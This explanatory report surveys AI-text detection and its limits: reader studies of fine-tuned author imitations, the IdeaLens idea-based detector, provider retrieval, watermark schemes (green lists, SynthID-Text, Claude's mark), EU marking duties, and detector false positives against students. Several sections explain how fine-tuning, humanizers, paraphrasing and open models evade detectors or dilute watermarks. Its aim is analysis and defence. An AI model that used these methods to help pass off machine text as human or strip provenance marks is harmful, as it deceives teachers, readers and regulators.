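A reader may also prefer one text to another without asking who wrote it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI and human imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs, nearly all studying for or holding a Master of Fine Arts. They received 20 excerpts by the author they were imitating, a description of the style and an outline of what to write, and wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt.

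The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They split the books into excerpts, had a model describe each excerpt's content, and trained GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. When judging style, readers also saw the passage by the real author. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the AI passage.

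| Readers | Question | AI with samples in the prompt | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The odds ratios in the paper's summary make the preference look larger than these percentages do. For MFA writers judging the style of the fine-tuned models, the odds ratio is 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the AI passage (0.74 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.9) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (about 0.35). These writers chose the AI passage about three times as often as the human one, not eight times. The table's percentages for prompted models were converted from the published odds ratios using the same relationship.

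A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports the expert preferences from this experiment as majority votes of three judges. On writing quality, the majority chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, and the AI passage in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures are consistent with the individual preferences, because a majority vote magnifies a consistent preference. The judges' written reasons help explain why the two groups disagreed about the prompted models. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the MFA writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

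Fine-tuning had an even larger effect on detectors. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted imitations but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. Neither detector flagged any of the human passages. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, so Pangram's 3% is a single passage, and both detectors have changed since. Still, the drop is far larger than the one Epoch AI found when models imitated authors from a prompt.

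This success is surprising because two other groups trained models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and failed to evade detectors. Those groups trained their models to rewrite finished AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained each model on a single author's complete works and had it write from an outline, so its input contained no machine-written prose. Either difference could explain their success.

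MFA writers were less likely to prefer prompted passages that scored higher on the AI detector Pangram. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this relationship, so expert readers and the detector seem to respond partly to the same features. General readers were much less sensitive to these features and preferred the prompted passages for quality, even though Pangram flagged nearly all of them.

The human passages in the experiment were by MFA writers imitating someone else's style from 20 excerpts instead of the complete works, so the results don't show that the models write as well as the authors they imitated. Chakrabarty and colleagues also didn't ask readers to identify the AI passage. In later interviews with 21 of the MFA writers, many said they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing, but this was self-reported rather than measured.

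Some less formal evidence comes from creative writing students. According to Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, the novelist Vauhini Vara reported in the New Yorker that some students preferred fine-tuned models' imitations of Junot Díaz, Sigrid Nunez and Tony Tulathimutte to the writers' own work, or couldn't tell them apart.

### Whether humanized text reads worse

Most of the evidence on how well commercial humanizers write comes from automatic raters. In the DAMAGE study, for example, GPT-4o usually preferred the original text. Wang and colleagues note that public leaderboards compare embeddings to measure how well a tool preserves meaning, which is a poor guide to whether a person would enjoy or believe the result.

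Amanda Caswell's August 2026 article for Tom's Guide, *I tested popular AI humanizers*, reports in its headline that the tools made her writing "much worse." This is one writer's opinion of her own text, so it is only an illustration.

Pangram wrote in August 2025 that the more fluent a humanizer's output is, the more likely Pangram's detector is to catch it. Geudens (2026), in *The absurd business of making AI writing worse*, takes this as evidence that worse prose is more likely to pass detectors. Pangram has a commercial interest in its claim, but some of the evidence supports it. For example, StealthRL evaded research detectors with text that GPT-5-nano rated far below ordinary paraphrases.

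The fine-tuned imitations avoided this trade-off. Readers preferred them to human writing in blind comparisons, and detectors missed almost all of them. But they were new literary passages from models trained on professional prose. A humanizer has to reword an existing essay while keeping its content, and it may alter facts in ways that a reader judging only style would overlook.

### Reading outside an experiment

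The annotators in the study by Russell and colleagues knew they were looking for AI text, which made up half of what they read. An editor or teacher who isn't looking for it may miss the same clues. Attention also fades. In the experiment by Loth and colleagues, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but declined after about 30, as participants increasingly labeled texts as fake. A teacher with a large class might have to read more than 30 essays.

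In online reviews, some readers accuse a book of being AI-generated without anyone asking them to. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* leaves open whether these readers can recognize AI text or only think they can.

The human articles that the expert panel judged were professionally written and edited American journalism, so its members might do worse on essays by students or people writing in a second language. They would also have to keep up with new models. One expert who had never used Claude relied heavily on words typical of ChatGPT, and caught 80% of Claude's articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in the same batch.

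Comparisons of short passages may favor AI writing. In a New York Times quiz from March 2026, more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI writing, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) notes that Claude chose the human passages and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that isolated passages don't require the coherence of a longer piece, where human writers would probably do better.

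*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) asked 15 avid readers to compare human and AI translations of book excerpts, then to compare them passage by passage a day later. The readers preferred the human translations. This is only weak evidence about whether readers would notice a machine-written plot or argument over the length of a book, because a translator works from an existing story.

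## Signals that do not depend on wording

A humanizer changes a text's wording, which is what most detectors and readers judge. The text's origin might still be recoverable from its ideas, a stored copy of the original, or the remains of a watermark. These signals are also evidence of different things, because the ideas and the wording can have different sources. The label "AI-generated" is only partly accurate when a person writes up a machine's ideas or a machine writes up a person's.

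### Ideas without the prose

Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to identify who came up with a document's ideas, regardless of who wrote the sentences. They define ideas as what the author decided to say, such as the claims, the events and how they are organized.

The researchers started with a million English web documents of at least 500 words, each of which Pangram had labeled as entirely human or entirely AI. They used language models to reduce each document to an outline that lists its points in order. Each point has a role, such as "attention hook" or "evaluation", and a short description of its content. The outline of one restaurant review, for example, opens with a contrast between people who dread winter and people who enjoy its fireplaces and hearty food.

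Outlines can copy phrases from the original, and a classifier could use those phrases to recognize human prose, so the researchers had another model paraphrase all the training outlines. This reduced the share of outline text from human documents that Pangram 4 labeled as human from 8.5% to 0.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned an open model to predict each document's Pangram label from the paraphrased outline alone. As a control, they trained ProseLens from the same base model, with the same documents and labels, but gave it the full text.

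Across 19 evaluations, a few of which used the team's own data, IdeaLens flagged an average of 91.1% of AI documents and 0.6% of human ones. Pangram 4 flagged 97.3% of the AI documents and 0.3% of the human ones, and ProseLens flagged 98.9% and 0.7%. IdeaLens flagged only one of 10,000 web pages from 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

If one collection of documents had IdeaLens's average rates, the total variation distance (TV) between its human and AI outlines would be at least 0.9. The TV between the documents themselves would be at least as large, because a program can compute each outline from its document. A humanizer that changed only the words could not remove that difference.

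Most of the difference is in the content of the points. Shuffling their order hardly affected IdeaLens's AUROC (0.993), while using only their roles, without the content, gave just 0.601. AI outlines tend to include details that would fit any similar subject, such as a loudspeaker's "premium audio fidelity", and to leave out costs and drawbacks. Human outlines more often include facts that affect the author's judgment, such as a camera reviewer's note that a hatch can't be opened when the camera is on a tripod.

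### Separating ideas from prose

To test whether IdeaLens responds to ideas, Rajendhran and colleagues had GPT-5.6 models write new versions of 237 human documents. Each successive prompt revealed more of the original, so more of the ideas came from a person, though a model still wrote all the prose.

| What the model received | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document and subject | 94.9% | 100% |
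| Genre, audience and tone as well | 91.1% | 100% |
| Central theme as well | 86.1% | 100% |
| Order of the roles as well | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Central theme and full outline | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| Full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% | 92.4% |

When the original documents were AI-written, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the new versions at every level, so a detailed prompt alone isn't enough to evade it.

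The test is somewhat circular, though. The last prompt contains an outline made by the researchers' own program, and that program recovers 99% of the same points from the new document, so IdeaLens scores nearly the same outline twice. The result shows that the prose has little effect on the verdict, but few people give a chatbot such a complete outline.

For the reverse case, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories they had never seen. IdeaLens flagged 34 (68%), Pangram 4 flagged four (8%) and ProseLens flagged none. With only 50 stories, the 95% confidence interval for IdeaLens runs from 54% to 79%. Of the 16 stories it missed, 12 had speculative or fantasy elements, and these generally added events or details about the imagined world.

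Part of the signal came from names carried over from the outlines, such as Mara for a character and Bellweather for a town. When the researchers replaced them with random names, IdeaLens's average AI probability for the human-written stories fell from 80% to 69%.

IdeaLens therefore gives evidence about who had the ideas, and a person could have written every word of a text it flags. This distinction came up in August 2026, when Pangram flagged a Wall Street Journal op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as fully AI-generated. Druckenmiller said he had of course used AI, and the paper's editorial page editor answered that what matters is whether an op-ed contains the author's original argument. IdeaLens gave the op-ed's ideas a 98.3% probability of being AI-generated. Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked. Records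 of the conversation with the chatbot would be much better evidence.

### Ideas after paraphrasing and humanizing

Translation is a severe test because it replaces every word. The researchers had a model write documents in 24 languages from a one-line description, then translated them into English. IdeaLens flagged 95.1% of the documents before translation and 94.2% after.

Paraphrasers and humanizers had more effect. These are the detection rates on AI documents in several of the benchmarks that the team tested:

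| Texts and rewriting | IdeaLens, original | IdeaLens, rewritten | ProseLens, original | ProseLens, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and stories, rewritten by a model | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Student essays, paraphrased | 99.4% | 88.7% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Essays, news and other texts, humanized | 96.5% | 84.6% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Jabarian and Imas's texts, humanized by StealthGPT | 90.3% | 57.9% | 99.7% | 64.1% |
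| Peer reviews, humanized | 67.7% | 86.0% | 100% | 99.0% |

IdeaLens's detection rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven benchmarks, some of which used simpler alterations, compared with 4.9 for Pangram 4 and 10.6 for ProseLens. IdeaLens, which ignores wording, was therefore no more robust to rewriting than Pangram 4, the best detector that uses wording. The rise on peer reviews is less informative because only 200 of them were humanized.

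Rajendhran and colleagues argue that the attacks that weaken IdeaLens also change the content, so the ideas no longer come entirely from the original model. The evidence for one paraphraser supports this well. The texts that IdeaLens still detected had kept 84% of their original points, while those it missed had kept only 34%.

The explanation works less well for StealthGPT. The texts that IdeaLens caught had kept 44% of their points and those it missed had kept 37%, so lost content hardly separates the two groups. The content StealthGPT adds may matter more. It sometimes invents sources, and IdeaLens treats specific, checkable sources as a sign of human ideas but cannot verify that they exist.

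IdeaLens rarely flags human writing that AI has only revised. In one collection of student essays, it flagged 0.5% of human essays after a model made minor corrections and 2.6% after a model rewrote them. Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% and 94.3% of them, respectively. For a school that allows AI editing but wants students to develop their own arguments, IdeaLens is the more relevant test.

### Training on a prose detector's labels

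IdeaLens was trained to judge ideas, but its training labels describe wording. Pangram labels a web page as AI if its wording looks machine-written, even if the ideas came from a person's detailed notes. Some labels must therefore be wrong about the ideas, and Rajendhran and colleagues didn't measure how much these errors reduced IdeaLens's accuracy.

IdeaLens could also have learned from the labels which subjects people tend to write about with AI. The experiment with increasingly detailed prompts is evidence against this. The least detailed prompt included only the document type and subject of a human text. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the texts generated this way, but only 3.4% of the human originals on the same subjects.

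A bigger practical problem is that stories by new models contain different ideas. IdeaLens caught 97% of stories by five older models, but for models released after the training data was collected, it caught 78.5% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.8% by GPT-6 Astra, and about 51% by both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Pangram 4 caught at least 99% from every new model, so the wording was easier to recognize than the plots, at least for a detector that its developers keep up to date.

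The verdict can also depend on chance, because the language model's outline of a document can vary from run to run. When the researchers outlined each document five times, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents but for only 52.5% of those near the threshold. Anyone judging a disputed essay would need to repeat the test.

### Searching a provider's records

In the 2023 paper that introduced DIPPER, Krishna and colleagues proposed a defense called retrieval, in which the company that runs a model stores all its outputs. To check a text, a program searches the store for the output most similar to it in meaning or shared vocabulary. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the program attributes the text to the model. A good paraphrase is easy to match because it keeps the original meaning.

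They tested retrieval on a store of 15 million outputs from one model. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, which was far better than the detectors they had tested against DIPPER. Sadasivan and colleagues later found that repeated paraphrasing weakens retrieval too. A humanizer that replaces much of the content, as StealthGPT does, would presumably also make the match harder to find.

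The more outputs a company stores, the more likely a human text is to match one by accident. Suppose a human text has a one-in-a-billion chance of being similar enough to any given output, and that these chances are independent. With 15 million stored outputs, about 1.5% of human texts would match at least one, and with a billion, about 63% would. The company would have to require closer matches as the store grew, which would make it miss more paraphrases. Short or common texts, such as a summary of a famous novel, are the most likely to match by accident.

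Retrieval also covers only text generated by the company that keeps the records. Someone checking an essay would have to ask every provider, and nobody has a record of what people generate with open models on their own computers. Storing every output is also a privacy risk, since chatbot conversations can contain medical, legal or business information. Even a service that returned only a yes or no could reveal that somebody had discussed a particular document with the chatbot.

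A match proves that the provider's model once produced very similar text, but not that the model was the author. If a student asks a chatbot to fix the commas in an essay, the corrected essay enters the store as the model's output, although nearly every word is the student's. The provider could settle the matter by looking at what the student typed, but that requires keeping and opening the whole conversation.

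The EU's code of practice on marking AI content includes this kind of record-keeping. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code presents logging and fingerprinting as complements to watermarks and signed metadata.

### How a watermark fades

A watermark puts the evidence in the text, so the provider doesn't have to store what the model wrote. Unlike an outline, the watermark consists of word choices, but the pattern is unrelated to style, and a humanizer without the secret key can't tell which words carry it.

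In the best-known design, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a program uses the key and the preceding text to pick a random part of the vocabulary, the green list, before the model chooses each token. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector recreates the lists with the key, counts the green tokens and computes

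*z = (G − γN) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)N)*

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The score measures how many standard deviations *G* is above the number expected by chance.

Suppose the green list contains half the vocabulary and a 200-token text has 140 green tokens. A human text would have about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so *z* is 40 ÷ 7.07 = 5.66. Fewer than one in 100 million human texts would score that high. Suppose a paraphraser then leaves the pattern intact at 60 of the 200 positions. At 70% green, those positions contribute 42 green tokens, and the other 140 contribute about 70 by chance. The total is 112 and *z* falls to 1.70, which about 4.5% of human texts would exceed.

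A longer text can reveal the diluted pattern. If 30% of the positions survive, a text of about 1,100 tokens has an expected score of 4, a score that about three in 100,000 human texts exceed. The same rewrite could therefore hide the watermark in a short answer but not in a long essay.

Replacing a token also affects the tokens after it, because each green list depends on the preceding text. If a list depends on one preceding token and someone replaces a fifth of the tokens at random, 64% of positions keep both their original token and their original green list (0.8²). If it depends on four preceding tokens, only 33% do (0.8⁵).

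Measurements consistently show that paraphrasing weakens watermarks, and how much depends on the rewriter and the length of the text. The watermark that Sadasivan and colleagues tested withstood one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER fairly well but not five. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) that detecting the watermark after strong paraphrasing by people took 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

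Watermarks held up less well in a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who used a detector to steer a paraphraser. Their published averages imply that detection of the two watermarks they tested fell from nearly 100% to between 20% and 25%. The detector, OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier, didn't have the watermark key, so the paraphraser damaged the watermarks without targeting them.

### The watermarks in Gemini and Claude

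Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Its method, SynthID-Text, leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the source of randomness that decides between likely words. In a simplified version, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution, and the key gives each possible token a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a tie is settled at random. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is exactly as likely as it was without the watermark. But the winners' scores are higher than chance would predict, and on average each is

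*½ + ¼(1 − Σp²)*

where Σ*p*² is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible tokens. For two equally likely words, the average is 0.625 instead of 0.5. If only one word is possible, it stays at 0.5 and that position gives no evidence. The full method uses many rounds of this contest for each token.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the same method for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on August 14, uses the name of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica* to show that the watermark cannot be applied where only one word can come next. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than other text. In a live test of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary Gemini responses.

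Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as supporting the text watermark, although some older ones don't carry it reliably in every configuration. The watermark also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The detector is available only in a private preview, and regulators, news organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organizations are among those that can apply.

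Restricting access to the detector makes the watermark less useful to an individual teacher or editor, but it may also protect the watermark, because humanizer companies can't easily learn whether a rewrite has removed it.

Both companies accept that rewriting can defeat the watermark. Google warns in its developer documentation that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it, but gives no detection rates for either. It also says it is debatable whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. The IdeaLens results suggest that the ideas in such text could still be recognizable as a model's.

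Whether a watermark survives depends more on how the humanizer works than on how human its output seems. If someone prompts Claude to write in a more human style, Claude still chooses the words, so the watermark should remain. If a different company's model rewrites the text, most of Claude's watermark may disappear, and the new text may carry that company's watermark instead. An open model running on the user's own computer can replace the words without adding a watermark. A base-model paraphraser like the one Xu and colleagues built could therefore remove a watermark and evade commercial detectors.

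Because each provider has its own key, a detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular provider's model was involved, but much weaker evidence of authorship. Anthropic notes that it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the new version. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the case of press officers who draft a release themselves and use Claude to clean it up or translate it. Proofreading may change too few words to leave a detectable mark, but a translated release would probably test positive.

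The absence of a watermark is weak evidence of human writing. The text may come from another company's model or an open one, or it may be too short or too heavily edited for detection.

### The European marking duty

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and place them on the market. PPC Land reports that providers must ensure that any text, images, audio or video their systems generate is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated."

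The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union amended the Act to give systems already on the market until December 2, so they must now comply too. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Article 50(2) doesn't require a watermark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying, calls for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible." Faegre Drinker reports that the code generally requires several layers of marking. Few layers are available for ordinary text. Signed metadata can identify an image file, but it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an essay, while a watermark stays in the text.

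OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built an effective watermark for ChatGPT but hadn't released it, partly because users might switch to competitors. A common duty to mark output weakens that reason, because users gain less by switching if most chatbots mark their output. According to Anthropic, about 190 organizations, including several major AI companies, have signed the code. But the duty is qualified by technical feasibility, so a provider can probably comply by using a watermark that a determined user can remove.

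The duty may also apply to humanizers. A company that sells an AI rewriting service in the EU develops a system that generates text, so it would seem to be a provider that must mark its output. Marking would defeat the purpose of many of these products. Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Humanizer companies could claim this exemption because they promise to preserve meaning, although their tools replace much of the wording and some of the facts.

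## Detectors in use and their errors on human writers

Schools and publishers rarely have a watermark key or access to a chatbot company's records, so they rely on human readers and on detectors that analyze wording. Detector errors can give students credit for essays an AI wrote, or lead to misconduct cases against people who wrote their own.

### Turnitin and humanizers

Turnitin sells plagiarism-detection software to universities and added AI detection in 2023. According to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025), the company added a feature aimed at AI paraphrasing in July 2024 and a controlled writing environment, Turnitin Clarity, in May 2025. That August, Turnitin (2025) announced that its detector could also identify text modified by "AI bypassers," its term for humanizers.

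Turnitin's humanizer detection works inside its existing AI report. According to the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025), the report's appearance and highlighting did not change, so instructors apparently get no separate notice that a student used a humanizer. The update applies to essays checked before August 27, 2025 only if they are run through the detector again.

Many universities use Turnitin's detector, but it's hard to judge from outside how well it works because the two main audits of humanized text, by Masrour and colleagues and by Jabarian and Imas, don't include results for it. Its error rates may be very different from those measured for Pangram and GPTZero.

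There is also little data on how many students use humanizers. Surveys cited in The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) found that about two-thirds of American students regularly use AI for schoolwork, but that figure covers all uses, including permitted ones. The same article describes how technology companies and start-ups use social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and detectors. *AI로 과제해도 걸릴 일 없다?* (이, 2026) cites a New York Times report that humanizers are spreading quickly on TikTok and YouTube, along with "autotypers." Autotypers enter text slowly or add typing errors, which could make a pasted essay look typed in a document's editing history.

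### Universities that have dropped detectors

In February 2026, Washington State University canceled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector but kept the plagiarism checker. Davis (2026) explained the decision to instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, using an estimate of false positives. The detector checked 148,547 assessments in fall 2024. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the low end of the range Davis attributes to Turnitin, it would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 of them.

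That estimate treats every assessment as human-written. If AI wrote a fifth of them, a 1% false positive rate would still produce about 1,190 false flags. Vanderbilt University made the same kind of estimate when it disabled the detector in August 2023. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes Vanderbilt's figure of around 750 wrongly labeled papers out of 75,000.

Davis also reports that a third of the university's hearings on AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence was a detector's result. Some of those students may still have used AI, so this figure is not the rate of false accusations.

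Some instructors objected to losing the tool. In a WSU Faculty Senate forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, one member passed on complaints that the university had made the change mid-semester without warning. The member added that unauthorized AI use was already widespread, especially in online courses and programs that require a lot of writing.

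Davis lists six American research universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases. The University of Waterloo switched it off in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias against students whose first language isn't English, according to its notice *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025). By October 2026, Agence France-Presse was describing a broader trend away from AI detectors in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026), published by Digital Journal. But Louisiana State University has a campus-wide Turnitin license, even though it acknowledges that the detector makes both kinds of error, according to WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026).

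Some British universities are dropping Turnitin, though only partly because of AI detection. Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, reports that Newcastle and Westminster have followed Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts. Southampton and Newcastle objected to proposed license terms on using student data for AI. Turnitin says it trains a classifier to detect AI writing but does not train a generative model. Westminster called AI detectors "probabilistic rather than conclusive" and complained that the plagiarism checker did little against students who generate their work with AI.

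Students have also challenged accusations in court. Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* describes Newby v. Adelphi University. Turnitin gave an undergraduate's essay an AI score of 100%, and the university recorded a violation and rejected his appeal. He sued, alleging that its decisions were arbitrary. Sever (2026) warns in *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* that universities risk legal liability if they treat a detector's result as conclusive.

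Plagiarism cases were easier to prove than AI cases. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism software, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that when a paragraph is copied, a university can produce the source and its publication date at a hearing. An AI score comes with no such source, so the student has nothing specific to rebut.

### Human writing that a model has edited

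Many people write a draft themselves and then ask a model to correct or improve it. Most benchmarks leave out such text and compare purely human writing with purely machine writing.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark that includes it. They started with 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, divided equally among news, stories and web pages. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each wrote a new text on the same topic as every human one. Each model then rewrote both the human text and its own, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. These are the detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate:

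| Detector | Text written by a model | The same text, rewritten by that model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

All three detectors flagged far fewer of the rewritten human texts than of the rewritten machine texts, although a model wrote the final wording of both. One likely reason is that the rewritten human texts keep some of the original writers' phrasing.

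The models also changed the human texts much more than their own, with an average edit distance of 0.60 compared with 0.35 (0 means no change). Perrone and Romano therefore don't attribute the whole gap to whether a human or a model wrote the original.

The rewritten texts still differed measurably from the human ones. Fast-DetectGPT separated the two with an AUROC of 0.874, which is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions is at least about 0.5.

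Pangram 4, by contrast, flags much of this kind of writing. Of the student essays that Rajendhran and colleagues used from the GEDE collection, it flagged 54.6% after minor corrections and 94.3% after a rewrite, while ProseLens flagged 45.8% and 77.1%. Pangram 4 flagged an average of 52% across ten benchmarks of human text that AI had polished, paraphrased or rewritten.

ARB and GEDE contain different texts and edits, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the difference makes sense, because Pangram's training data includes human documents that a model has partly edited. Pangram 4 also has a separate label for AI-assisted text. Rajendhran and colleagues reduced its three labels to two for their tests, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the corrected essays a teacher would see labeled as fully AI-generated.

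### Whether these flags are errors

Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* defines a false positive as "fully human-written" text that the detector identifies as AI. A flag on a student's essay may therefore not count as an error if a chatbot corrected the commas, though the student would consider it one if the university allows such corrections.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes two ways to interpret a detector's flag on text lightly edited with AI. The flag is correct if any AI editing makes a text AI-generated, but it is a false positive if the text counts as human writing with some assistance. The same detector can therefore have a high detection rate under the first interpretation and a high false-positive rate under the second.

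Dycke and colleagues (2026), cited by Perrone and Romano, recommend that benchmarks specify the minimum share of AI-written tokens that makes a document AI-generated. Without that threshold, two benchmarks can label the same document differently, and a detector trained on one will seem to make mistakes on the other.

Older detectors are poor at measuring how much a model has edited a text. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested detectors on human texts that models had polished to different degrees. The detectors often flagged minimally polished text and had trouble distinguishing it from heavily edited text.

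Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, compared AI-edited texts with their human originals to measure how much had changed, then trained a model to estimate that amount from the edited version alone. The score suits a rule that limits how much AI may edit, but it doesn't identify what kind of help the writer had. A translation changes every word while keeping the author's argument, and a single added paragraph could contain the main idea of an essay.

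Rajendhran and colleagues cite the publisher Springer Nature and the machine learning conference ICLR as organizations whose policies increasingly depend on who came up with the ideas. Under such a policy, Pangram could correctly flag a manuscript as worded by a model even though the author had broken no rule.

### Writers in a second language

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% as machine-written. Many detectors at the time relied on perplexity, which tends to be lower when writers have a limited vocabulary and choose common, predictable words.

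Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT make the essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, and the share flagged fell to about 12%. The detectors were therefore more likely to classify the essays as human-written after AI had edited them.

Goldbach cited the 61% figure in Newsweek in November 2026 as evidence that detectors fail, although the test is more than three years old and the detectors it covered have since changed or disappeared.

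Later studies disagree about whether detectors are biased against people whose first language isn't English. Waterloo cites two from 2025 that found such bias against students. But *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence of it in detectors built for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The researchers could train their detectors on a large number of human essays from the same test, including many by non-native speakers. The bias therefore isn't inevitable, but a detector trained mostly on other kinds of writing might still have it.

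Sever describes a lawsuit by a French-born student in Yale's executive MBA program, whom the university accused of using AI on a final exam. The student alleges that Yale denied him due process and discriminated against him as a non-native speaker. These are only allegations, but they show why a university's lawyers may not be satisfied with an average false-positive rate.

### People who humanize their own writing

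Someone who fears a false accusation might run their own essay through a humanizer before submitting it. There is little evidence on how many people do this, but the experiments give some idea of what would happen.

Honest writers who run their own text through an AI rewriter to avoid being flagged would probably raise their risk in most cases. The detectors in ARB flagged 1% of the human originals, because Perrone and Romano set the thresholds to produce that rate. After a model rewrote the texts, Binoculars flagged 15% and Fast-DetectGPT 31%. These rates are low for anyone trying to catch AI use, but an honest writer's risk is 15 to 31 times as high as before. The risk would be higher still with Pangram 4, judging by the 94.3% of human essays it flagged after a rewrite. In Shill and Nandi's two-sided tests, paraphrasing human texts with DIPPER also raised most detectors' false-positive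 rates.

The TOEFL essays are the exception, but the detectors had already flagged most of the originals. Rewriting might therefore help students whose own writing a detector mistakes for AI, if they knew which detector their teacher used. For most people, submitting the original is safer. It also avoids the changes to facts and quotations that commercial humanizers often introduce, and the student has nothing to explain if the teacher asks about software.

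### What a flag means in practice

The chance that a flag is correct depends on both the detector and how common AI text is. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are humanized AI text and 900 are human, with a detector that catches 57% of humanized text at a 5% false-positive rate, as Jev did in Wang and colleagues' test on federal texts. The detector correctly flags 57 essays, misses the other 43 humanized ones, and wrongly flags 45 human essays (5% of 900). About 56% of its flags are therefore correct.

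In general, if *p* is the share of humanized essays, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

*share of flags that are correct = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)*

If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were humanized, the same detector would correctly flag about six and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. If half were humanized, 92% of flags would be correct. A university usually doesn't know what share of its essays were humanized.

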